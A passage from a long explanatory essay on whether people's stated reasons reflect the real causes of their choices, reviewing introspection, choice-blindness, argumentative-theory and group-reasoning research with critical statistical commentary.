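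The researchers asked some students whether their overall liking for the teacher had affected the three ratings, and Nisbett and Wilson report that these students strongly denied it. The researchers asked other students whether the three features had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said they disliked him partly because of how he looked, moved and spoke.

The accent gives the best evidence of the three features. Someone acting coldly may also smile less and move differently, so the teacher's appearance and mannerisms might not have been quite the same in both films. His accent was the same in both, so the students' different opinions of it probably came from how he behaved, and they were wrong to deny this. Nisbett and Wilson went further and said that the students had exactly inverted the true relationship, but the experiment does not quite establish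 that. Once the teacher's coldness had made his accent irritating, the irritation could have made the students like him even less. In that case, the accent would be a real cause of their dislike, but they would have missed that his coldness had made it irritating.

People can also blame something that had no effect. In another of the studies, students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall outside. Fifty-five percent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but the group's average ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet. The noise could still have lowered some students' ratings and raised others', which an average would not show. The experimenter had also apologised for the noise before asking about it, which may have suggested the answer. When the distraction was a badly focused picture, most students correctly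 said it had not affected their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. The two researchers turned out to be no better than the participants at guessing what would have an effect. But studies chosen this way cannot show how often people are wrong about their choices in general.

### Comparing people with outsiders

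If people explain themselves by applying common theories about causes, outsiders who hold the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this in 1977 with an observer comparison, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details:

- whether the file described her as physically attractive
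- whether it said that she had an excellent academic record
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant

The readers rated how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic and flexible she would be with clients, and how intelligent she was. They then said how the details had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how they would feel about someone if they knew she was physically attractive.

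Because the details varied from file to file, Nisbett and Bellows could calculate each detail's real effect by subtracting the average rating without it from the average rating with it. They then correlated the readers' reports with these real effects and with the observers' answers. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| What people rated | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' answers |
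|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Readers were very accurate about intelligence, a trait for which most people agree on what should matter. But the observers did just as well, with a correlation of .98 between their answers and the real effects. For the other three ratings, readers and observers were similarly inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used the same theories, and that a report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

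The intelligence ratings do not show whether the readers introspected, because the readers could have introspected correctly while the observers had a theory that happened to be right. The other ratings are more informative because, if the readers had examined their own thinking and made mistakes, there is no obvious reason their mistakes should match those of people who had never read the file.

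However, the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one compares only five pairs of numbers. With so few pairs, a correlation has to be about .88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and those for agreement with the observers were only .77 and .84. If we treat the five details as a sample of the things that might have influenced the readers, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.85 to .91. Nisbett and Wilson's statement that accuracy was "literally nil" for these ratings is therefore too strong.

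Averages can also hide differences between people. Suppose the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant two points more and had no effect on another, and both reported an effect one point too low. Their average report would be wrong, but their reports would differ because the coffee had affected them differently. Each woman read only one version of the file, so comparing average ratings cannot show whether this happened.

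Smith and Miller reanalysed the study and reached the opposite conclusion, that it contained clear evidence that people have access to their own mental processes. They also criticised the statistical tests in several of Nisbett's studies, and thought researchers should ask when people have such access, not whether they have it. Newell and Shanks point to later experiments in which people explained their own judgments better than observers did. The claim that people never have an advantage over observers is therefore hard to defend, and later studies measure this advantage more directly.

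A follow-up by Beauvois and Cambon (1997) suggests another reason why people may be accurate. They compared people who read to form an impression with people who read to memorise the information. Reports matched the real effects only in the memorising group. Beauvois and Cambon's analysis suggests that this group had probably used theories about causes to make the judgments. Someone who rates an applicant as intelligent because she believes that good grades are a sign of intelligence can use the same belief to explain her rating. Her explanation would then be true, and not by luck, because she used that belief to make the rating.

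### Explaining a choice that one did not make

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) argues that the debate about observers stalled partly because researchers could not say what a genuine introspective report would look like. Johansson and colleagues used a card trick to get explanations that were clearly false, which they could then compare with ordinary ones.

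In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter asked people why they had chosen that face. In some of these cases, the experimenter had secretly used a second card to switch the photographs, so people were looking at the face they had rejected. Across all versions of the experiment, people noticed no more than 26 percent of the switches, even counting those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. When they did not notice, they usually explained a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

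The researchers had expected people to be less emotional, less detailed and less certain when explaining their choice of a face they did not prefer. But independent raters who scored the explanations without knowing which were which found no differences on any of these points.

Johansson and colleagues then looked for subtler differences in a new set of explanations. Eighty people each saw 15 pairs of faces and had four seconds to choose a face from each pair. The experimenter asked each person to explain six of their choices, but switched the faces before three of those explanations. This produced 480 explanations. People noticed 66 of the 240 switches (27.5 percent). After the researchers removed the explanations for those switches and some faulty recordings, 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of switched ones remained.

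Participants gave confident, specific reasons both for faces they had chosen and for faces that had been switched. One person praised the "evenly sized irises" of a face they had chosen. Another said a switched face had "a generous nose". The researchers asked half of the participants only for their reasons, which averaged about 20 words. They encouraged the other half to keep talking for up to a minute, in case longer explanations would be easier to tell apart.

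Johansson and colleagues compared explanations of real choices with explanations of switched ones. They counted how often different kinds of words appeared in each set, and they also used latent semantic analysis, a computer method that places texts close together if their words tend to occur in similar contexts. They found at most a few differences with either method.

In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a similar trick with moral opinions. People marked on a paper survey how far they agreed with various statements. As they turned the pages, a slip with some of the statements came away and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor everyone's e-mail could now appear to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent failed to notice at least one of two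 reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. This figure counts people, not reversals, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for faces. Other researchers have since used the same idea to show people their own arguments as if they were someone else's.

### How often people confabulate

Unlike the stockings study, these experiments can show that a stated reason was not the real one. If a participant says that she chose a face because of its earrings, and the face she really chose had none, the earrings cannot have been the reason. If she is sincere, she is confabulating. Choice blindness is therefore strong evidence that healthy people can confabulate about a choice they made moments earlier, and that a listener may not be able to tell.

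It is tempting to conclude that people confabulate about their real choices as well, since the two sets of explanations are so alike. But the explanations could be alike for either of two reasons:

- Everyone chooses the face with the nicer eyes and remembers doing so. When the experimenter switches the faces, people look at the new face, find something to like about its eyes and mention that.
- Everyone chooses by an overall impression that they cannot describe. Whichever face they are looking at, they make up a reason about its eyes.

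The recordings would sound the same whether the explanations of real choices were all true or all false. Comparing explanations of real and switched choices therefore cannot show what share of the explanations of real choices are confabulations. The comparison is compatible with any share from 0 to 100 percent. The rate at which people miss the switches does not show this share either, because it measures how often they fail to notice a change in the photograph.

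The switches that people failed to notice may also be unrepresentative. Someone who picked a face because of its earrings is probably more likely to notice when the earrings disappear. If so, the missed switches would include an unusually large share of choices made for no definite reason. People also had only a few seconds to choose between strangers' faces, and nothing depended on the result. An explanation of why someone left a job or changed religion, by contrast, may rest on months of conscious thought.

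### Politeness, memory and changes of mind

Researchers should call an explanation of a switched choice a confabulation only after showing that the participant meant it as an account of her original choice. Some participants may have noticed that something was wrong and kept quiet. Asking again in an interview afterwards would identify some of them, but others might stay silent to avoid embarrassing the experimenter or admitting that they had played along.

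Others may have been unsure and done what the question seemed to require. "Why did you choose her?" implies that the person chose this face, so they might, like Swati, answer with a justification. This is more of a concern for the longer explanations, because the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked what else the person had thought of. The shorter ones are better evidence because the experimenter said as little as possible. Paying people to point out mistakes would be a stronger check on whether they were just being polite.

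People may also have forgotten which face they chose. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *I would not have done that*, tested how well people remember recent decisions. In one experiment, 100 people chose one of three boxes in each of 60 rounds. One box held gems worth points, and the others held worthless stones. Each box had a label showing how many items it held. After every choice, people saw the contents of all three boxes. After finishing, they went through the same 60 rounds again and earned points for repeating their original choices.

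They repeated 66 percent of them. Suppose that people either remember a choice or guess at random among the three boxes, and let r be the share they remember. They will repeat all of the choices they remember and a third of the rest, so

r + (1 − r) ÷ 3 = .66

and r is about .49. Even this may be too high, because a person who has forgotten her choice can repeat it by making the same decision again.

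People correctly repeated 70 percent of the choices that had won gems and 63 percent of those that had not. When they got a choice wrong, they picked whichever of the two remaining boxes had the higher number about 65 percent of the time. That would have been a sensible choice originally, because a box with more items might hold more gems and there was no penalty for stones. One of the three positions never contained gems, and people had gradually learned to avoid it, but when they tried to repeat their choices, they avoided it from the beginning.

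Sawa and colleagues concluded that people fill gaps in their memory with what they think they would have done, or what they would do now. In another experiment, 300 people searched a grid for black squares while trying to avoid white ones. They touched 13.8 white squares on average in the first round. About two minutes later, they tried to repeat exactly the same guesses but touched only 8.6. Most realised they had touched fewer the second time, but those who thought they had touched the same number had touched about five fewer.

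People do have some sense of when their memory is failing. In a third experiment, similar to the one with the boxes, people rated their confidence after each attempt to repeat a choice. Their confidence averaged 61 out of 100 when they were right and 47 when they were wrong.

These experiments test whether people remember what they chose, not why they chose it. But someone who works out what she chose could work out her reasons in the same way, by asking what would have made sense. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's mechanism, except that she may be using a theory about herself as well as one about people in general.

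Forgetting is probably less common in the experiments with faces, because the experimenter asked for reasons immediately after each choice rather than after dozens of others. Still, a brief look at two strangers may leave only a faint memory. Forgetting which face she chose would explain why a participant misses the switch, but she would still be confabulating if she sincerely said she had chosen the switched face for its eyes. Poor memory makes it harder to apply the result to people who know what they chose. Anna can see her answer on the page, so it would be hard to persuade her that she had picked the bank teller.

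A participant may also look at the switched face again, find that she likes its eyes, and come to prefer it. Giving reasons can also change a preference. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, review experiments in which people who analysed the reasons for their feelings became less satisfied with what they had chosen and worse at predicting their own behaviour. Wilson and Dunn think that people do not know all of their real reasons, so they name plausible ones that come easily to mind, then adopt the attitude those reasons support, at least for a while. If this happens with a switched face, the participant's reason may explain her new preference, but it is still a false explanation of her original choice.

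People may not notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, who asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including the busing of children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who agreed on it. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against them. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it.

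The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned them that they would check the answers against the earlier survey. On average, the students who had once supported busing remembered having opposed it. None said that the discussion had changed their position, and most said that it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought. A student who now opposed busing because of the arguments she had heard could describe those arguments accurately and still be wrong if she said that they had only confirmed her opinion.

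## Reasons as arguments meant for other people

When experimenters switched the photographs, people readily gave specific reasons for choices they had not made. Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests where such reasons come from, but not why people produce them so easily instead of saying "I don't know". In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them.

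### From intuition to argument

Mercier and Sperber distinguish reasoning from inference. People infer whenever they form a new belief or expectation from what they already have in mind, as when they see from someone's face that the person is angry. On this theory, they may be aware of the conclusion but never of the process that led to it. To reason, they must have in mind both the conclusion and a reason that supports it.

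Applied to Anna, the theory gives this sequence:

1. She reads the sketch, and "feminist bank teller" strikes her as more probable.
2. Someone asks her why, or she expects that someone might.
3. She looks for something that supports her answer. Linda's resemblance to a feminist comes to mind and seems good enough, so she stops looking.
4. Her listener has his own intuition about whether resemblance supports the answer, and either accepts her reason or objects.

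Anna uses intuition twice, first to reach her answer and then to recognise a good reason for it. Mercier and Sperber compare this to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Most people find the argument convincing at once, but philosophers still disagree about why it is a good one.

Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Mercier and Sperber warn against confusing the steps of an inference with those of an argument. The steps of an inference are mental events, each causing the next, while the steps of an argument are statements meant to support a conclusion. A person can therefore give a sound argument for a conclusion she reached some other way. Lehrer's lawyer, for example, had a sound argument but believed the conclusion because of the cards.

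The theory allows that reasons sometimes produce beliefs. Someone who accepts the conjunction rule only after following its derivation believes it because of the derivation. The claim that people are never aware of an inference is a separate assumption, because people could have evolved to argue and still observe some of their own mental steps.

### Persuading and justifying

Mercier and Sperber define a trait's function as an effect that explains why the trait evolved and lasted. People both run and walk on their feet, but the human foot suits walking better, so walking is its main function. Similarly, people can use reasoning for many things, but they think it is best suited to argument.

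Their explanation starts with the risks of listening. People learn a great deal from each other, but a speaker may be mistaken or dishonest. Listeners therefore consider how much to trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. This caution protects them from falsehoods but also leads them to reject some truths.

When listeners do not fully trust a speaker, the speaker can offer an argument to persuade them. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin merely tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans, so Martin gets his message across and Sarah avoids a wasted trip.

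In their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber added that people also give reasons to justify themselves and protect their reputations, and judge others by the reasons they give. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (Dogramaci, 2020) discusses this second function at length.

Persuading someone and justifying oneself are different aims. When Martin mentions line A, he wants Sarah to believe something about the subway, and his own motives hardly matter. When Dana explains to a friend why she kept the $20, she wants the friend to keep thinking well of her, and she may not care whether the friend would have kept it too. The minister who talks about child obesity may want both to win support for the tax and to look public-spirited.

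The second function matters more for stated reasons, because "Why did you do that?" is often a request for a defence. In the book, Mercier and Sperber call the causal role that people give to reasons "largely fictitious". They think people choose reasons more for their value as justifications than for their psychological accuracy. Evidence about how people argue cannot establish this view without evidence about what produced their behaviour.

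### What the theory predicts

Mercier illustrates the theory's predictions with another conversation, in which Sarah and Martin are choosing between an apartment in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Martin prefers Brooklyn, and listing Soho's attractions won't persuade Sarah, so he looks for points in Brooklyn's favour. If people reason mainly to persuade, they should show myside bias when they produce reasons.

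It also makes sense for Martin to start with a weak argument. He says his commute would be shorter, and Sarah replies that hers would be longer. He then points out that she goes to work only twice a week. He could have prepared for this objection, but she might instead have said that she has had the longer commute for years, or that the new one would take her through unpleasant parts of the city. It takes less effort to wait and see which objection she raises. The theory therefore predicts that people will have low standards for their own reasons, which Mercier calls laziness.

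Listeners lose out when they accept a bad argument, but also when they dismiss a good one. They can therefore be expected to be demanding but fair, especially when they disagree with the conclusion. People who disagree should also reach better answers by talking than by thinking alone, because each person has to convince someone who can reject weak arguments.

Mercier and Sperber review much evidence for myside bias. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues, people put saliva on a strip of paper to test for an enzyme deficiency. When the researchers said the test often gave false alarms, people with a worrying result used this warning to question the test, while people with a reassuring result gave the warning little weight.

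The bias can also help people find the right answer. In one version of the four-card task, the rule was that every member of a group had a certain trait. Group members who found the trait unflattering chose the right cards more than half the time, while everyone else did so less than 20 percent of the time. Those group members wanted the rule to be false, so they looked for a card that could disprove it. People who fail the ordinary task may therefore be able to look for a counterexample but have no motive to.

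In 2011 Mercier and Sperber were mostly reinterpreting results that psychologists already knew, which support a theory less than successful new predictions do. They also had to distinguish their theory from the more usual view that people reason to correct their intuitions. Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, notes that good results from group discussion do not favour either view, because the usual view does not imply that groups reason badly. To distinguish the two views, researchers need cases in which the option that is easiest to defend is not the best one.

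Suppose a shop sells a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. It then adds a third, which costs as much as the better camera but takes worse pictures. Nobody has a good reason to buy the third camera, but its presence tends to make people favour the better one, which is now clearly superior to one of the alternatives. In a comment published with Mercier and Sperber's article, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb report that this effect grew when people had to justify their choices to others. It disappeared when the researchers prompted people to think about regret beforehand.

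Suppose a shopper buys a good camera instead of a cheap one, and says she chose it because it was better than a third camera at the same price. That is a poor justification for preferring it to the cheap one, but it may be exactly why she chose it. If people choose an option because they can defend it, the defence is part of how they decide.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

A fair test of whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own must use equally good arguments in both cases. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, met this requirement by using a version of the choice-blindness trick to have people unknowingly judge their own arguments.

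In their first experiment, 237 people recruited online solved five short logic problems. For each one, they picked one of five answers and wrote a reason. They then saw the problems again with a reminder of their own answer, plus an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

For the fourth problem, the researchers gave participants a false reminder of their own answer. People who had picked a wrong answer read that they had picked the right one, and people who had picked the right answer read that they had picked the most common wrong one. The answer and argument from "another participant" were really their own. To reject the argument, they had to keep an answer they had not picked.

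A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage in which people gave a quick, intuitive answer before writing a reason.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Of those, could name the altered problem | 32% | 40% |
| Rejected their own argument, among those who missed the switch | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
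| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

As the theory predicts, more than half of those who missed the switch rejected an argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were also more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones, so they were not simply dismissing whatever a stranger said.

The main figures leave out everyone who said they had noticed, which in the first experiment was more than half of the participants. Many of these people may not have noticed at all. The researchers asked them only after describing the trick, and most could not say which problem had changed. Suppose that everyone who had really noticed could name the problem, and that the others picked one of the five at random. If n is the share of this group who had really noticed, then

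n + (1 − n) ÷ 5 = .32

and n is .15. On these assumptions, only about 8 percent of all participants had noticed the switch.

Leaving out everyone who said they had noticed was cautious, but it changed the mix of people. In the first experiment, 64 percent of those with the right answer said they had noticed, compared with 41 percent of those with a wrong answer. The remaining group therefore had a larger share of wrong answers than the original one, and people reject wrong answers more often. This makes little difference to the total, because with the original mix and the same rejection rates, the overall rate would still be just over half.

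A more serious difficulty is that the trick changed both who seemed to have made the argument and which answer people thought they had given. Someone who had picked a wrong answer now saw the right one presented as her own. She may have kept it because she could see that it was right, without thinking much about the argument.

The second experiment partly answers this objection by showing that seeing the problem again did not help by itself. Among people who later missed the switch, 53 percent gave the right quick answer to the altered problem, and 43 percent were right after writing a reason. The figure rose to 64 percent only in the last stage, which was also the first time the researchers had drawn anyone's attention to the right answer. The researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some people the false reminder without any argument.

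Writing a reason did little to change people's quick answers. Of the 164 people in this comparison, 23 changed their answer while writing, and people abandoned wrong answers about as often as right ones (17 and 13 percent). Trouche and colleagues conclude that people were mostly justifying answers they had already reached. That seems right, but a reason given for a quick answer can still be accurate. An argument that a person later rejects may also have influenced her at first, because people can fall for a bad argument and see through it a few minutes later.

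### When listeners are unfair

People are not always so fair to arguments they disagree with. In a 1979 experiment that Mercier and Sperber discuss, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods but reached opposite conclusions, and people thought the one contradicting their opinion was much worse.

Mercier and Sperber reply that these people were mostly producing counterarguments to defend an opinion they already held. The danger is that this reply could explain any result. The theory's defenders could say that people were evaluating an argument if they judged it fairly and producing their own arguments if they didn't.

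Mercier makes the claim easier to test by predicting when people will seem unfair. Someone who objects to a newspaper article gets no answer, so her objections accumulate and she may end up more opposed. In a conversation, the other person can answer her objections. He cites research in which messages promoting flu vaccination had little effect, while discussions with experts increased support for it, though the experts' authority may have contributed to the increase.

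*Replies to Critics* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) reports another test, in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to affect their ratings. Mercier and Sperber add that a person may privately recognise a good argument and still reject it in public, as a party member might when someone challenges the party's platform.

### How groups reach better answers

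Groups do much better than individuals on the four-card task. In one study, 70 to 80 percent of people solved it after discussing it in small groups, compared with the usual 10 to 20 percent of people working alone. Group members may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have followed whoever sounded most confident. In 2014, Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

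Forty-two students first answered the bat-and-ball problem and two like it. After each answer, they read one argument that an earlier participant had given. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one changed their minds 45 percent of the time. None of the students with a right answer changed it after reading an argument for a wrong one. The arguments were in print and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious", so the students could not tell how confident the writer had been.

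The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

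Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39 percent changed their minds after reading an argument for the right one. People who were surer of their answer were no less likely to change it. The researchers also tested the argument on a version that asked whether a married person was looking at another married person. The argument is invalid there because the answer depends on whether Linda is married, and it persuaded only one person in 26. People evidently responded to the argument's logic and not just its wording.

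The researchers then asked students to solve the original puzzle, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 percent. In all 11 groups where at least one member already had the right answer, the whole group adopted it, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of those groups. Three other groups found the answer even though no member had found it alone.

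An increase of this size does not require groups to discover anything new. If a share p of people can solve a problem alone, and anyone who solves it convinces the rest, the chance that a group of n people gets it right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 22 percent chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group of four has a 63 percent chance of including at least one person who can solve it. Discussion can therefore improve answers a great deal just by spreading the best one. Some students also learned how to solve the puzzle, since 39 percent then solved two new ones alone.

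Discussion also helps people answer the question about Linda the bank teller. In 2010 the economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that people committed the conjunction fallacy much less often when they could consult others, and that groups of three did better than pairs. If 15 percent of people answered correctly on their own and always convinced the others in their group, 28 percent of pairs and 39 percent of groups of three would answer correctly.

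People do not always accept good arguments, though. Most of the students who read Tversky and Kahneman's two arguments about Linda preferred the one about resemblance. The argumentative theory can explain some of this, because most of them probably favoured that answer already and would have judged an argument for it leniently. But they also read the valid argument, and should have accepted it if they were demanding but fair judges. In a discussion, someone could have answered their doubts about it.

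In another example, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $10 each time, or $20 in all. Some people subtract $10 because he bought the horse back for $10 more than he had sold it for. The psychologists Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that showing these people the correct calculation did not change their minds unless the explanation also dealt with the imaginary loss.

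Mercier and Sperber reply that these people had no group discussion, and that their own calculation already contained the correct one, which therefore gave them no reason to drop the extra step. This is a fair reply, and it suggests that stated reasons can be useful even when they come after the answer, because someone who mentions the $10 loss tells the others what they need to address.

Discussion was less reliable, however, with a similar problem about a stamp collector. Trouche and colleagues found that only 8 of the 13 groups of ten-year-olds in which at least one child had the right answer adopted it, and that confident children with wrong answers often prevailed.

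Groups also do less well when everyone agrees from the start, because the members keep adding arguments for the same view and nobody checks them. Mercier and Sperber describe an exception, a committee of twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. The members could have pushed each other to demand that all slaves be freed immediately, which was unrealistic at the time, but they settled on ending the slave trade first. Mercier and Sperber suggest that discussion helped because the members agreed on the goal but not on how to reach it.

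### Whether it pays to persuade people of what one already believes

The argumentative theory is also a claim about evolution, so it has to explain how myside bias helped the people who had it. Dogramaci doubts that it did. A speaker would clearly gain by making others believe whatever suited her, but myside bias helps her spread what she already believes, whether or not that benefits her. If she convinces others that berries grow by the river, they may help her gather them, or they may eat them all.

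Dogramaci considers what evidence each person might have:

- If both have the same evidence, the speaker's view is no more likely to be right than the listener's, and by pushing it she will spread mistakes as often as truths.
- If the speaker knows that she has better evidence, she can simply share it, and needs no bias.
- If she has better evidence without realising it, arguing for her view might bring it out. But the same habit would make her defend her view just as hard when her evidence was worse.

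In reply to a draft of the paper, Mercier said that it works best for everyone to assume at first that their own beliefs are true and let listeners sort the true from the false. Dogramaci asks why this would uncover the truth more efficiently than yielding more easily when others disagree.

One possible answer is that people save effort by dividing the work. *The Enigma of Reason* describes two engineers, Ella and Dick, who must choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. Each could study the advantages and drawbacks of both. But if Ella looks only for points for the suspension bridge and against the cantilever bridge, and Dick does the opposite, each needs to find only half as many arguments.

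Dogramaci objects that few everyday decisions are as complicated as designing a bridge, and that the reasons that matter are usually easy to find. When people miss them, myside bias is often the cause. He also thinks that even if people search better when they argue for one side, the example doesn't answer the main question of why human minds work that way.

His objection seems strongest for factual beliefs in which the speaker has no personal stake. Martin has an interest in persuading Sarah to choose Brooklyn, because he wants the shorter commute. Mercier and Sperber had already said, in reply to earlier critics, that people argue for claims that they benefit from having others believe. Their reply explains why people argue for what they want, but not why they would defend every opinion they hold.

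Dogramaci also asks how self-justifications can help anyone decide whom to trust if people often make up their motives. One answer is that a stated reason can commit the speaker. A minister who says that she voted for the tax to protect children's health will look bad if she later votes to cut school meals. Her stated reason may help people predict her later votes, even if it wasn't why she voted for the tax. This works only if people remember what she said and hold her to it.

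### Reasoning with nobody listening

Several commentators on the 2011 article thought Mercier and Sperber had undervalued the reasoning people do alone. Jonathan Evans, who had studied the card task with Wason, accepted that reasoning might have evolved for argument but thought people had since put it to wider use. He pointed out that politicians had not used nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the results. He also cited evidence that people sometimes hold back an intuitive answer when they can't find a justification for it. In such cases, looking for a justification affects which answer they give, even if it didn't produce the intuitive one.

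The philosopher Keith Frankish suggested that people also argue with their future selves. Someone who has made a difficult decision may collect reasons for it so that she won't be tempted to reopen it next week. If he is right, the reasons in a private diary could be as one-sided as those given in a conversation.

Drawing on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran proposed that private reasoning is a conversation people have learned to hold in their heads, but that people use it mainly to work out what to believe. They also thought that if people reasoned only to persuade, discussion should make them better at defending their views, not more willing to change them.

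Mercier and Sperber answer that persuasion is only half of their theory, since listeners reason to find out what is true. They accept that solitary reasoning may have a function too, but doubt that it is the main one. If people reasoned mainly to work things out for themselves, it would be odd for their thoughts to take the form of a debate, which programmers generally don't use when they write reasoning software.

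This reply doesn't explain why people would be so bad at reasoning alone. As Dogramaci points out, early humans must often have had to solve problems by themselves, and unbiased reasoning would have helped them. He contrasts this with eyesight, which is limited to a narrow range of the sun's light partly because eyes first evolved in water, where that range travels best. Nobody has shown that human reasoning evolved in conditions where thinking alone was of little use.

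### Learning from one's own behaviour

On Cushman's account of rationalization, making up explanations can also be useful when nobody is listening. People often act from instinct, habit or social norms without working out what would be best, but these influences can contain useful information. An instinct may reflect dangers that killed other animals, and a habit may reflect what has worked in the past. A person who asks what beliefs and desires would have made sense of her action can put some of this information into a form she can use in later decisions.

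Suppose Carla always turns left when she drives home from work. She formed the habit over many trips because the left-hand road tended to be quicker, though she never compared the two roads. When a colleague asks why she goes that way, she says the road has less traffic. She wasn't thinking about traffic when she turned, so her answer is false as an account of her thoughts, but it is probably true of the road, and she can use it to give a visitor directions.

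Mercier and Sperber argue that a made-up reason is useful because of its effect on other people, while Cushman argues that it is useful because the person who makes it up learns from it. Both accounts can be true, but they predict different behaviour. If people make up reasons for an audience, the reasons should change with the audience. If they do it to learn from their own behaviour, they should also do it in private and then rely on the new beliefs when they make decisions.

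The camera experiments partly support the first account, because people chose differently when they had to answer to others. Wilson and Dunn review experiments that count against the second account, because analysing reasons made people less satisfied with their choices. But Cushman claims only that the beliefs and desires people adopt are useful on average, and a preference may be harder to put into words than a fact about traffic.

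### Reasons that suit an audience

If the argumentative theory is right, people choose their reasons partly by what they expect listeners to accept, but those reasons can still be true. Most people find resemblance convincing, so Anna may cite it whether she relied on it or guessed. Her stated reason would be true in the first case and false in the second.

Acceptable reasons often match how a person reached a decision, because people usually learn to decide by the same standards they use to judge others. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic because a test found bacteria can give her colleagues that reason. Expecting to defend a choice can also lead a person to choose the option that is easier to defend, and then the reason helps cause the choice because others will accept it.

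A stated reason is more likely to differ from the real cause when the real cause would sound irrelevant or shameful. A shopper could hardly justify her choice of stockings by saying that they were on the right, and the panel member who preferred Tim to Arya could hardly defend his choice by mentioning Arya's ethnicity. A person looking for an acceptable reason would pass over such causes even if they came to mind.

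Researchers could measure the effect of the audience by asking people to explain the same choice to different listeners. The minister might tell reporters that she voted for the sugar tax to reduce child obesity, and tell her fellow shareholders that she did it for the profits. She may have had both motives, but she voted only once, so the difference between her answers must come from something other than the process behind her vote.

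## How accurate self-reports are when checked against behaviour

Someone who explains a choice in a psychology experiment usually has less to gain by bending the truth than a minister choosing her words to suit her audience. The accuracy of the explanation then depends mostly on what the person can notice or remember about their own thinking. Three years after Nisbett and Wilson's review, Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) proposed a model of which reports should be accurate.

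### What people can report

In this model, people can report only the items they are holding in attention, which are few, perhaps four at once. Someone who multiplies 45 by 17 in her head may think of 315 (45 times 7) on the way to 765, and she can say so as she goes. If she adds 3 and 4, the answer just comes to her and she has no steps to describe. Practice can also leave people with no steps to describe in longer tasks, because steps that once needed attention become automatic.

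Accuracy should therefore depend on when and how a researcher asks. People who think aloud put into words what they already have in mind. Ericsson and Simon expected this to slow them down a little without changing how they think, though Lucas's eye-tracking results on the card task cast some doubt on this. People who report straight afterwards still have some of their thoughts in mind but must recall the rest, and they may recall the wrong thing. Asking people later why they reached a conclusion is riskier, because the reason may never have been in their minds. If it wasn't, they have to work out an answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson described.

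Some questions also make it easy to give the expected answer. If a researcher asks "Did you break the problem into parts?", anyone can say yes. But someone who, without prompting, describes parts that suit the problem very likely remembers them.

One well-known experiment seemed to show that people know more than they can say. Verplanck and Oskamp had people state a rule before placing each card in one of two piles. When the researchers rewarded correct placements, people placed about 72 percent of the cards correctly but stated a suitable rule only 48 percent of the time. The psychologists Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that people who don't know the answer will still pick the right pile half the time. If k is the share of cards for which people knew the answer, then

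k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = .718

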